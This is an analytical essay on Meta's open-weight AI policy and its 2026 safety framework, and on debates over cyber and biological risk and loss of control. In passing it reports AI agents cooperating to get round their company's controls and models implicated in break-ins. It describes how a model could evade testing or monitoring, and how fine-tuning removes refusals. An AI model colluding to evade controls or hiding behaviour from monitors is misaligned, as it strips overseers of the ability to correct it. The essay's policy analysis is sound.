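Zuckerberg developed the argument much further in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on 10 August 2026. His defence of open release assumes that people will have superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, within a few years, whereas Clegg had defended Llama 2 three years earlier by calling Meta's models quite stupid. Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He told Alex Heath that he wanted to challenge the view in Silicon Valley that powerful models are inherently dangerous and must therefore stay centralised (Heath, 2026). In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of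 the specific risks that others discuss.

His essay gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, he says a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to strengthen every system.

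PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, noticed that Zuckerberg compares AI controlled by one owner with AI available to everyone, but skips the possibility that everyone has access and some people have much more of it. That outcome is likely, because Meta plans to auction extra computing power. Two opponents in a lawsuit could have the same AI lawyer, but the one who buys a thousand times as much computing power can have it prepare a far more thorough case.

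Ellen Goodman raises a related objection in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), that companies can dominate as effectively by controlling computing power as by controlling secret weights. Meta is one of five companies that own about two-thirds of the world's computing power, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Open weights do give people some independence. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Meta later decides and can choose whose computers to run it on, but it still has to buy or rent those computers.

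Zuckerberg's two arguments also conflict. In 2024 he counted on institutions having more computing power than the people they needed to check, but in 2026 he wanted a balance that "favors individuals". A government can also use the computing power that helps it stop criminals to monitor dissidents. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said of the 2024 letter that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that poorer countries with young institutions would have less protection against AI-powered attacks (TIME). Zuckerberg acknowledges in the essay that democracies constantly have to balance freedom against security. They do so mainly through courts, elections and laws, which publishing weights does not replace.

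### Whether states would steal closed models anyway

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent the theft of weights. He concluded that closed models would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while universities and small businesses went without.

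Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg could answer that giving it away does no additional harm if hostile actors will steal it anyway.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a better objection. A state that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it. Heim also thought companies could protect weights more easily than ideas. An employee can memorise a method, but the weights run to hundreds of gigabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them.

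Mowshowitz added that if nobody could keep a model secret, the sensible response would be to prepare to stop dangerous models from being built, because everyone would eventually have any model that existed. Zuckerberg's premise therefore supports open release only if the world would be safe if everyone had the model, which critics dispute.

Withholding Muse Spark Open would have denied China very little, since Chinese companies now publish better open-weight models. The strongest American models, however, are still closed and worth stealing.

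### Attack and defence in software

Both men assumed that when attackers and defenders get better AI, defenders gain at least as much. This is most plausible in software. A company can search its own program for flaws before releasing it, usually with more information than an attacker has. Once programmers have written a fix, they can copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing.

More computing power helps here because it lets a defender search more thoroughly. But Miotti replied to the letter that "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to succeed every time. Suppose a program contains 100 serious flaws. The defender, with plenty of computing power, has a 95% chance of finding each one, and the attacker, with much less, has a 10% chance. If the searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)¹⁰⁰,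 or about 39%. If the defender's success rate rises to 99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how Zuckerberg and Miotti can both be partly right. The defender's greater computing power reduces the danger, but an attacker with far fewer resources can still get in. Better models could eventually take the defender close to 100%. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would mean proving that a program has no flaws of a given kind, much as Lean checks a proof in mathematics. Such a proof wouldn't stop a fraudster from talking someone into giving up a password.

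The best evidence for giving defenders open models comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which meant submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords from leaving the company.

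Zuckerberg's essay cites this case as an example of a company using open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's account instead describes using the model to reconstruct what the attackers had done, which is also valuable. The case still supports the July 2026 letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights private did not prevent it.

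Closed developers could fix much of this problem by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered their strongest hacking models to selected defenders before wider release. But someone has to choose those defenders, and a small charity or a town council is unlikely to be among the first chosen. Open weights are available to such defenders, and to every attacker, without anyone's permission.

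Timing matters as much as access to models. If a developer publishes a model that is much better at finding flaws, attackers can start using it that day, while defenders need weeks or months to repair old systems. After the PHP fixes in October, some organisations restricted access to their sites while they installed them.

Zuckerberg recognises this in his own proposals. He wants the government to see new models early, and he allows that it may need "some period of advantage" in using them. He also expects that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than attackers. All of this requires companies to hold back their best models for a while, so it is a better argument for publishing weights after a delay than for publishing them at once.

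### Attack and defence in biology

Defenders cannot send everyone a fix overnight after a biological outbreak, because they have to identify the pathogen, then design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment. "A virus can spread and kill in days," Miotti said, "while deploying a treatment can take years."

Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a July 2026 post on Anthropic's position on open weights. Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Amodei concluded that developers should settle such questions by "rigorous pre-release testing", and that nobody should assume the answer in advance (Anthropic).

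Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in rules that make open ones harder to publish. But its CEO, Dario Amodei, did not ask for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

More computing power helps a defender much less against a virus than against a software flaw. Suppose designing a vaccine takes one month, and testing, making and distributing it takes another 11. With ten times the computing power, the defender might finish the design in three days. The total would fall only from 12 months to a little over 11, because the rest of the work happens in clinics, factories and lorries.

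Attackers face physical limits too. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial rarely completed the core tasks even with the best models of the day, and computing power would not have made their cells grow any faster. Biology favours the attacker only once a dangerous and contagious pathogen exists, because the pathogen, unlike the vaccine, spreads by itself.

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risk more cautiously than hacking. In the essay he recommends "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and regulators to approve new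 treatments faster.

Some of this is sensible. Better models will change little if attacks are rare mainly because few people want to commit them, but a model that teaches the necessary skill could change a great deal if attacks are rare because would-be attackers lack it. We cannot tell from the historical record which explanation is right. Controls on materials would help in either case, but much less if Amodei is right that an attacker could use widely available ones. Faster approval would shorten one of the slow stages of defence.

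Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on what he would do if he turned out to be wrong. "If we begin to see harmful examples emerge", he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy". PPC Land points out that he gives no threshold, means of monitoring or procedure for deciding. The first harmful example might be an epidemic, and by then Meta could only stop publishing new models.

Newton made the same objection in August 2026, writing that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can’t iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but his criticism does not depend on trusting him. Zuckerberg would reply that restricting scientific abilities also slows the search for cures, and that faster science is the best protection over the long term. Even if that is true, a release can do harm before the cures arrive.

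### Many AI systems checking one another

Zuckerberg also applies the idea of a balance of power to loss of control. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict. In his essay, he proposes that billions of people have agents that serve their users' goals and compete with one another, and that several companies build models with different values. He regards a company that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself as the most dangerous case, because nothing outside the company could check those models.

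The break-ins of 2026 somewhat support his argument, because they involved models with private weights. If one developer's system went badly wrong, the rest of the world would be safer with capable systems of its own.

Newton sees the same incidents as a reason for much more caution. He complains that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who has the power, when the urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems at all. If developers can't reliably constrain an agent in a test, giving it to everyone creates many more opportunities for it to go wrong. Anthony Aguirre doubts that anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people. This supports the same objection, because competition between agents protects people only if at least some of the agents do what their owners want.

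There is also little evidence that AI agents check one another naturally. OpenAI's agents cooperated to get round the company's controls. Agents built on the same open-weight model might share the same faults. Zuckerberg's proposal for several companies with different values would reduce that problem, but a very popular open model could make it worse.

Zuckerberg responds to concerns about control by arguing that billions of people would not trust their private affairs to agents that acted against them. If billions do come to use and examine personal agents, he writes, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This extends the argument from scrutiny, and it is too optimistic. People can judge whether an agent books the right train, but they learn little from that about how it would behave on a task they have never given it. Many people also keep using products they distrust.

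Mowshowitz raised a further difficulty in 2024, which was that people competing through their agents would each be under pressure to give their agent more authority and to take humans out of its decisions. Once the weights are public, a government that wanted to slow that competition could do so only by monitoring computers everywhere.

Zuckerberg's essay also describes a case in which relying on computing power could fail. An AI that improved itself until it got 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity could become more powerful than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that the companies committed to empowering people build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while reserving "the significant majority" for people's own goals. This safeguard would depend on how a few very large companies divided their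 computing power, whether or not they published any weights.

Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and to favour controllable tools over systems that replace people. According to a podcast summary from the Future of Life Institute, he also wants limits on access and legal liability. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees more with Zuckerberg. He told Chan and Ortutay that people need shared access to open AI to protect voting and benefits systems from AI hackers. But he thought only Meta would gain if everyone used its models, and he hoped for as much competition as possible.

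Few of these critics want to abolish open models. Mowshowitz called the choice between having open models and having none a false one, and he was content with the release of Llama 3.1. He wanted a cap on how capable open models could be at a given time, or at least ordinary safety rules for them. Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In the essay, Zuckerberg warns that restricting what people can do with AI leads to centralisation, but he also gives Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria that a model must meet before release.

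## How Meta's release rules changed as its models grew stronger

Zuckerberg set a condition on open release long before he wrote about superintelligence for everyone. In April 2024, as Meta released the first Llama 3 models, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he favoured publishing weights but had not committed to publishing everything. He said Meta would withhold a model if there were a "qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. He did not specify which change would count or how Meta would test for it.

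In the same interview he mentioned a commercial limit on releases. Meta earned its money from its apps, so it could afford to give models away, but he said the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product. Meta could therefore keep a model closed either because it thought the model was dangerous or because it wanted to profit from it, and outsiders would see the same result.

### The first framework and the July 2025 memo

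Meta turned the safety condition into written rules by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* linked the timing to promises that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul and were due to meet by a summit in Paris a week later. Meta called the document a first iteration and expected to revise it.

These rules covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and named six catastrophic outcomes. One was an automated break-in to a large company's network, even if the company followed the best security practices, such as keeping every program up to date. Meta sorted models into three levels of risk. It would stop developing a "critical" model, would not release a "high" one, and could release a "moderate" one.

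The main test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which set a high bar for calling a model dangerous. A model that helps a poisoner does not uniquely enable the attack if people can already download another model that gives the same help.

In July 2025, two years after Clegg had reassured the public that Meta's models were stupid, Zuckerberg warned that they might become too capable to release openly. In Meta's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised care about what to open-source and gave a new reason for caution, writing that he had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable.

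### What the 2026 framework covers

Meta replaced its rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of the 2025 document, on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The framework applies to any model that Meta trains with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and to smaller models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones elsewhere.

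Meta's rules now cover three areas: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which is new. For each area, Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, the chains of events that could lead to them (*threat scenarios*), and the abilities a model would need to play a part.

The hacking outcomes Meta considers are destructive break-ins, automated attacks through undiscovered flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. Meta now considers break-ins to networks with typical security, whereas in 2025 it considered only very well-defended ones, so a model can count as dangerous at a lower level of skill. Fraud was among the harms that Blumenthal and Hawley raised in 2023.

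The chemical and biological outcomes range from unskilled people making known weapons to experts designing new pathogens. Meta lists summarising technical information for non-experts among the abilities that could help unskilled people. LeCun had assumed that repeating public information was harmless, but Meta now treats explaining it as a possible danger.

To assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, Meta looks for failures in two means of control: testing a model before use and monitoring it in operation. It does not try to predict what the system might do once nobody can stop it. A model could defeat testing by recognising a test and behaving well until it ends, or defeat monitoring by disabling the monitor or hiding its behaviour.

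Meta's framework covers an outcome only if people could not already bring it about, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. This amounts to a fixed baseline, so Meta could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to another model such as Kimi K3. But elsewhere in the framework, Meta defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use "existing AI models". In such a study, a model as dangerous as its predecessors would show no uplift. Meta doesn't say which comparison takes priority.

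### From tests to a rating

Meta first records how it plans to deploy a model, including whether it will publish the weights, and chooses comparable models to measure it against. It typically tests a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if they failed. It also withholds some tests from the teams training the model so that they can't train it to pass.

To rate a model on hacking, for example, Meta first tests it on simple challenges, such as breaking into a single computer with few defences. The score is *pass@10*, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten tries. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and need not test it on realistic attacks.

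If each try is independent and has a probability *p* of success, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. It reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. This threshold is fairly cautious, because a model can go on to the harder tests while failing most of its individual tries. But someone with a private copy can make more than ten tries. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a pass@10 of under 10%, but with 367 tries, the number OpenAI considered for gpt-oss, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

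Meta provisionally rates models that reach 75% as high, and won't deploy them until it has tested them on realistic tasks. It would confirm the rating if, for example, a model completely broke into a simulated company network within ten tries without setting off an alarm, or wrote working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to writing such code when, with hints, it exploited most of the recently disclosed flaws that Moonshot gave it. An open-weight model could therefore plausibly earn a high rating under Meta's rules by late 2026.

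Meta examines a model more closely for loss-of-control risk if it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, as leading agents now can. Meta then checks whether the model can do the work of a senior Meta research engineer, or can identify and evade monitoring undetected.

Meta also considers how a model tends to behave. For example, it would accept a model that scores at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These limits are lenient for a model that people will trust with their messages and money, although Meta says it may revise them.

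### What each rating requires

The table compares the consequences of each rating under the two versions.

| Rating | What earns it in version 2 | Rule in 2025 | Rule since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting | Stop | Develop with safeguards, and deploy only if they bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
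| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |

Meta lowered the threshold for rating a model high risk but also relaxed the consequences of that rating. A model is now rated high risk if it is "a material factor" in a possible catastrophe, even if attackers could cause it without the model. Meta can still release such a model if it builds good enough safeguards, whereas in 2025 the rating meant that Meta would not release it.

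Relying on safeguards makes sense for a closed model that its developer can filter and monitor, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but it depends on judging correctly whether the safeguards work. Meta's example of an acceptable result for biological weapons is that the model gives safe answers to at least 80% of dangerous requests normally. When people use known tricks to get round its refusals, the minimum falls to 40%, so up to 60% of those requests could get unsafe answers.

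Meta's promise to protect the weights also has a loophole. At the critical level, Meta promises measures against theft and tampering only so far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't attach at the high level, where the danger is smaller.

### Who decides

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk assign the rating together. The director carries out the assessment but works under Wang, who must approve every deployment. Wang also leads the laboratory that builds the models and is responsible for making them competitive. Employees can report breaches confidentially, and Meta promises not to retaliate against them, but their reports also go to Wang.

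In version 2, the board of directors oversees Meta's compliance in general but has no stated duty to approve a rating or a release. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay went further by having the board approve the safety criteria. If the board sets strict criteria, Wang will have less room to adjust them when a launch is due. The board's approval is still a limited check on Zuckerberg, who chairs the board and controls most of the shareholders' votes.

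### The rules for publishing weights

Version 2 has no separate threshold for open-weight models. For a closed model, Meta has to consider attackers who send clever requests through the paid interface, and for an open-weight model it must also consider people who can change the model's behaviour "through continued training".

Meta has to allow for attackers training the model further. When it measures what the model can do, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could achieve, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also has to consider whether the safeguards would still work after an attacker's training.

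Few safeguards would survive the release of a model's weights, given how cheaply Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals. So if Meta applies its own rules strictly, a high risk rating still rules out publishing the weights until someone invents safeguards that are much harder to remove. The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" then affects almost only closed models.

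If Meta applies its rules loosely, it could release a high-rated model once the unmodified version reliably refuses harmful requests. Meta says it "would additionally consider" attackers who retrain the model, but it sets no score that the safeguards must reach after retraining, and its example of 80% and 40% doesn't include retraining.

Meta must publish a report on each frontier model "in a timely manner", with the ratings, the test results and its reasons for deployment. It must also update the report promptly if circumstances change the risk. The document gives the example of a closed model becoming open. The rule is sensible, but a prompt update can still come after the release, too late to affect the decision to publish.

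### Muse Spark in April 2026

Muse Spark was the first model to launch under version 2. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) summarises the safety work. Meta tested the model with and without protections, found "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", and published a fuller Safety & Preparedness Report. The summary does not rate the three areas individually or explain why Meta kept the weights private. According to the summary, the same standards apply to open and closed models.

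Meta filtered the training data, taught the model safe behaviour and the reasons for it, put guardrails around the product, and monitored use for problems. Only the filtering and the safety training would carry over to a released model, and how much the filtering helps depends on what Meta removed.

Meta wrote that its evaluations confirmed Muse Spark lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose loss-of-control risks. Meta's safety work therefore still included the argument that a model was too weak to be dangerous. This version was much better than Clegg's because Meta limited it to one model and one kind of danger, and tested it first.

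Meta disclosed a break-in four months later, which a senator's office attributed to Muse Spark 1.1. The incident doesn't prove the April finding wrong, because the framework defines loss of control as a situation that people cannot feasibly reverse. But it exposes a gap in the rules. Meta's loss-of-control thresholds concern models that defeat testing or monitoring. Meta lists failure to contain a model among the emerging risks that need more research, and no threshold yet depends on it.

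### Muse Spark Open in October

Six months after the launch, Meta published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Meta had trained it further to resist misuse when people run it on its own, with no guardrails around it, according to a passage Lambert quotes from the model card, the technical description that comes with the files. The card still recommends that developers add their own guardrails.

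Muse Spark 1.3, a better model, was already out, so some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the open one. Lambert thinks it more likely that Meta started from version 1.2, in which case the training lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point. Honest users would then lose little. The small drop also suggests that the training changed which requests the model refuses far more than what it can do, so someone who undid the training would probably recover nearly all of Muse Spark 1.2's abilities.

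On the same day, PyTorch, a software project that developers use to build and train models, released tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Meta's announcement recommended these tools. Most people will use them for harmless purposes, such as teaching the model a company's procedures. But the tools make retraining by people outside Meta an expected use of the product, and a fair safety assessment has to allow for it.

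Meta said that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". By October Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so these thresholds may differ from the ones it used in April.

If the new rules resemble version 2, the model could have met them in two ways. Meta might have rated its risk moderate or lower before adding any safeguards, even after training it to be as dangerous as possible. That would be a strong case for release, of the same kind as OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Or Meta might have rated the risk high and relied on the extra safety training to reduce it, which would be a much weaker case. The announcement does not say which happened, and it mentions no test in which Meta retrained the model as an attacker would.

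Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". It therefore released the weights before it published the full evidence that they were safe to release. The delay matters because Meta can't withdraw the model if outsiders later find a mistake in the case for releasing it.

Stronger Chinese models were already public, which is some reassurance about marginal risk, but Meta claimed that the model had met the thresholds in Meta's own framework.

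### Muse Wonder

Three days before that release, Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid interface, and subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming service, can use both models, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). On traditional tests, Lambert ranks them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

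Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, at launch, Meta had not said whether it would ever publish Wonder's weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* describes training the models to refuse harmful requests while still helping developers find flaws in their own code. It also promises a full safety report soon, but does not present keeping the weights closed as a safety measure.

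Meta's technical account contains a good safety reason for caution. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in later training and on tasks it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Wonder did better than Spark on the others. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which benefits more broadly from the same kind of further training.

Meta presents this versatility as an advantage for customers, since a personal agent constantly meets situations nobody planned for. But an attacker's fine-tuning is also further training, so someone who trained Wonder on ordinary hacking puzzles might gain more skill at attacks the puzzles did not cover than they would by training a weaker model. The versatility also makes it harder for Meta's testers to be sure they have found everything the model can do. This is an inference from Meta's results,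 which did not include any attacks.

### Safety or money

Meta seems to have kept Muse Spark closed in April mainly for commercial reasons. *Life After Llama* (2026) interprets the launch as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, which open weights would have made harder. Meta had spent billions of dollars on the new laboratory, as Kahn reported, and the resulting model was good enough to sell.

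The October release supports the same conclusion. If the first Muse Spark had been too dangerous to release openly, version 1.2 should have been at least as dangerous, and the world's defences had only six months to improve. The extra safety training could explain Meta's change of mind only if the company believed attackers wouldn't remove it. A more innocent possibility is that Meta had not yet tested the April model as an open release and didn't want to delay the launch.

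Safety is a more plausible reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, since the model is close to the best in the world and open rivals are some way behind. But Meta also charges for it, and would lose income if other companies could run it more cheaply. Without a published rating of high or critical, outsiders have no reason to think Meta kept the model closed because of the framework.

In 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its best model at the time. In October 2026 it released a model that Muse Spark 1.3 and both Wonder models had already overtaken. Meta was now selling its strongest models and giving away an older one, although eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* called the plan a return to the open-weight strategy. The change fits either a commercial or a safety motive, because it is good business and also gives defenders some time with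 the better model.

Lambert reports that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy Muse Spark Open, and that products using it must display the words "Built with Muse". These licence terms protect Meta's revenue and reputation.

Meta's motives would be easier to judge if it had a model that no longer earned much money but still had a high risk rating. Keeping those weights private would mean giving up goodwill and free improvements from outside developers for the sake of safety. The public record so far contains no such case. Meta withheld the giant Behemoth model in 2025, but said it did so because training was unfinished.

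### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act gives Meta another reason to think about how it releases a model. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. It exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

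The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Constantin (2026) made this point in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* in September, when Meta would not say whether it planned to open Muse Spark 1.3.

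As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than three times the European threshold but well below the 10²⁶ at which Meta's framework applies automatically. Muse Spark Open is harder to classify. Only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters are active for any one token, so it would cross the European threshold after about 40 trillion tokens.

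Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence restricts commercial use. Muse Glimmer, which is far smaller and has a standard open-source licence, is a much better candidate. The exemption therefore applies mostly to models that are both freely licensed and comparatively weak.

Constantin wrote that the decision about Wonder's weights would determine how Meta files the model in Europe. That is true only if Wonder falls below the threshold for systemic risk, which is unlikely for a model that Meta advertises as being at the frontier. If Wonder is above the threshold, publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from any of the safety duties. It would also make the duty to report serious incidents harder to meet, because Meta could not see what happened on other people's machines.
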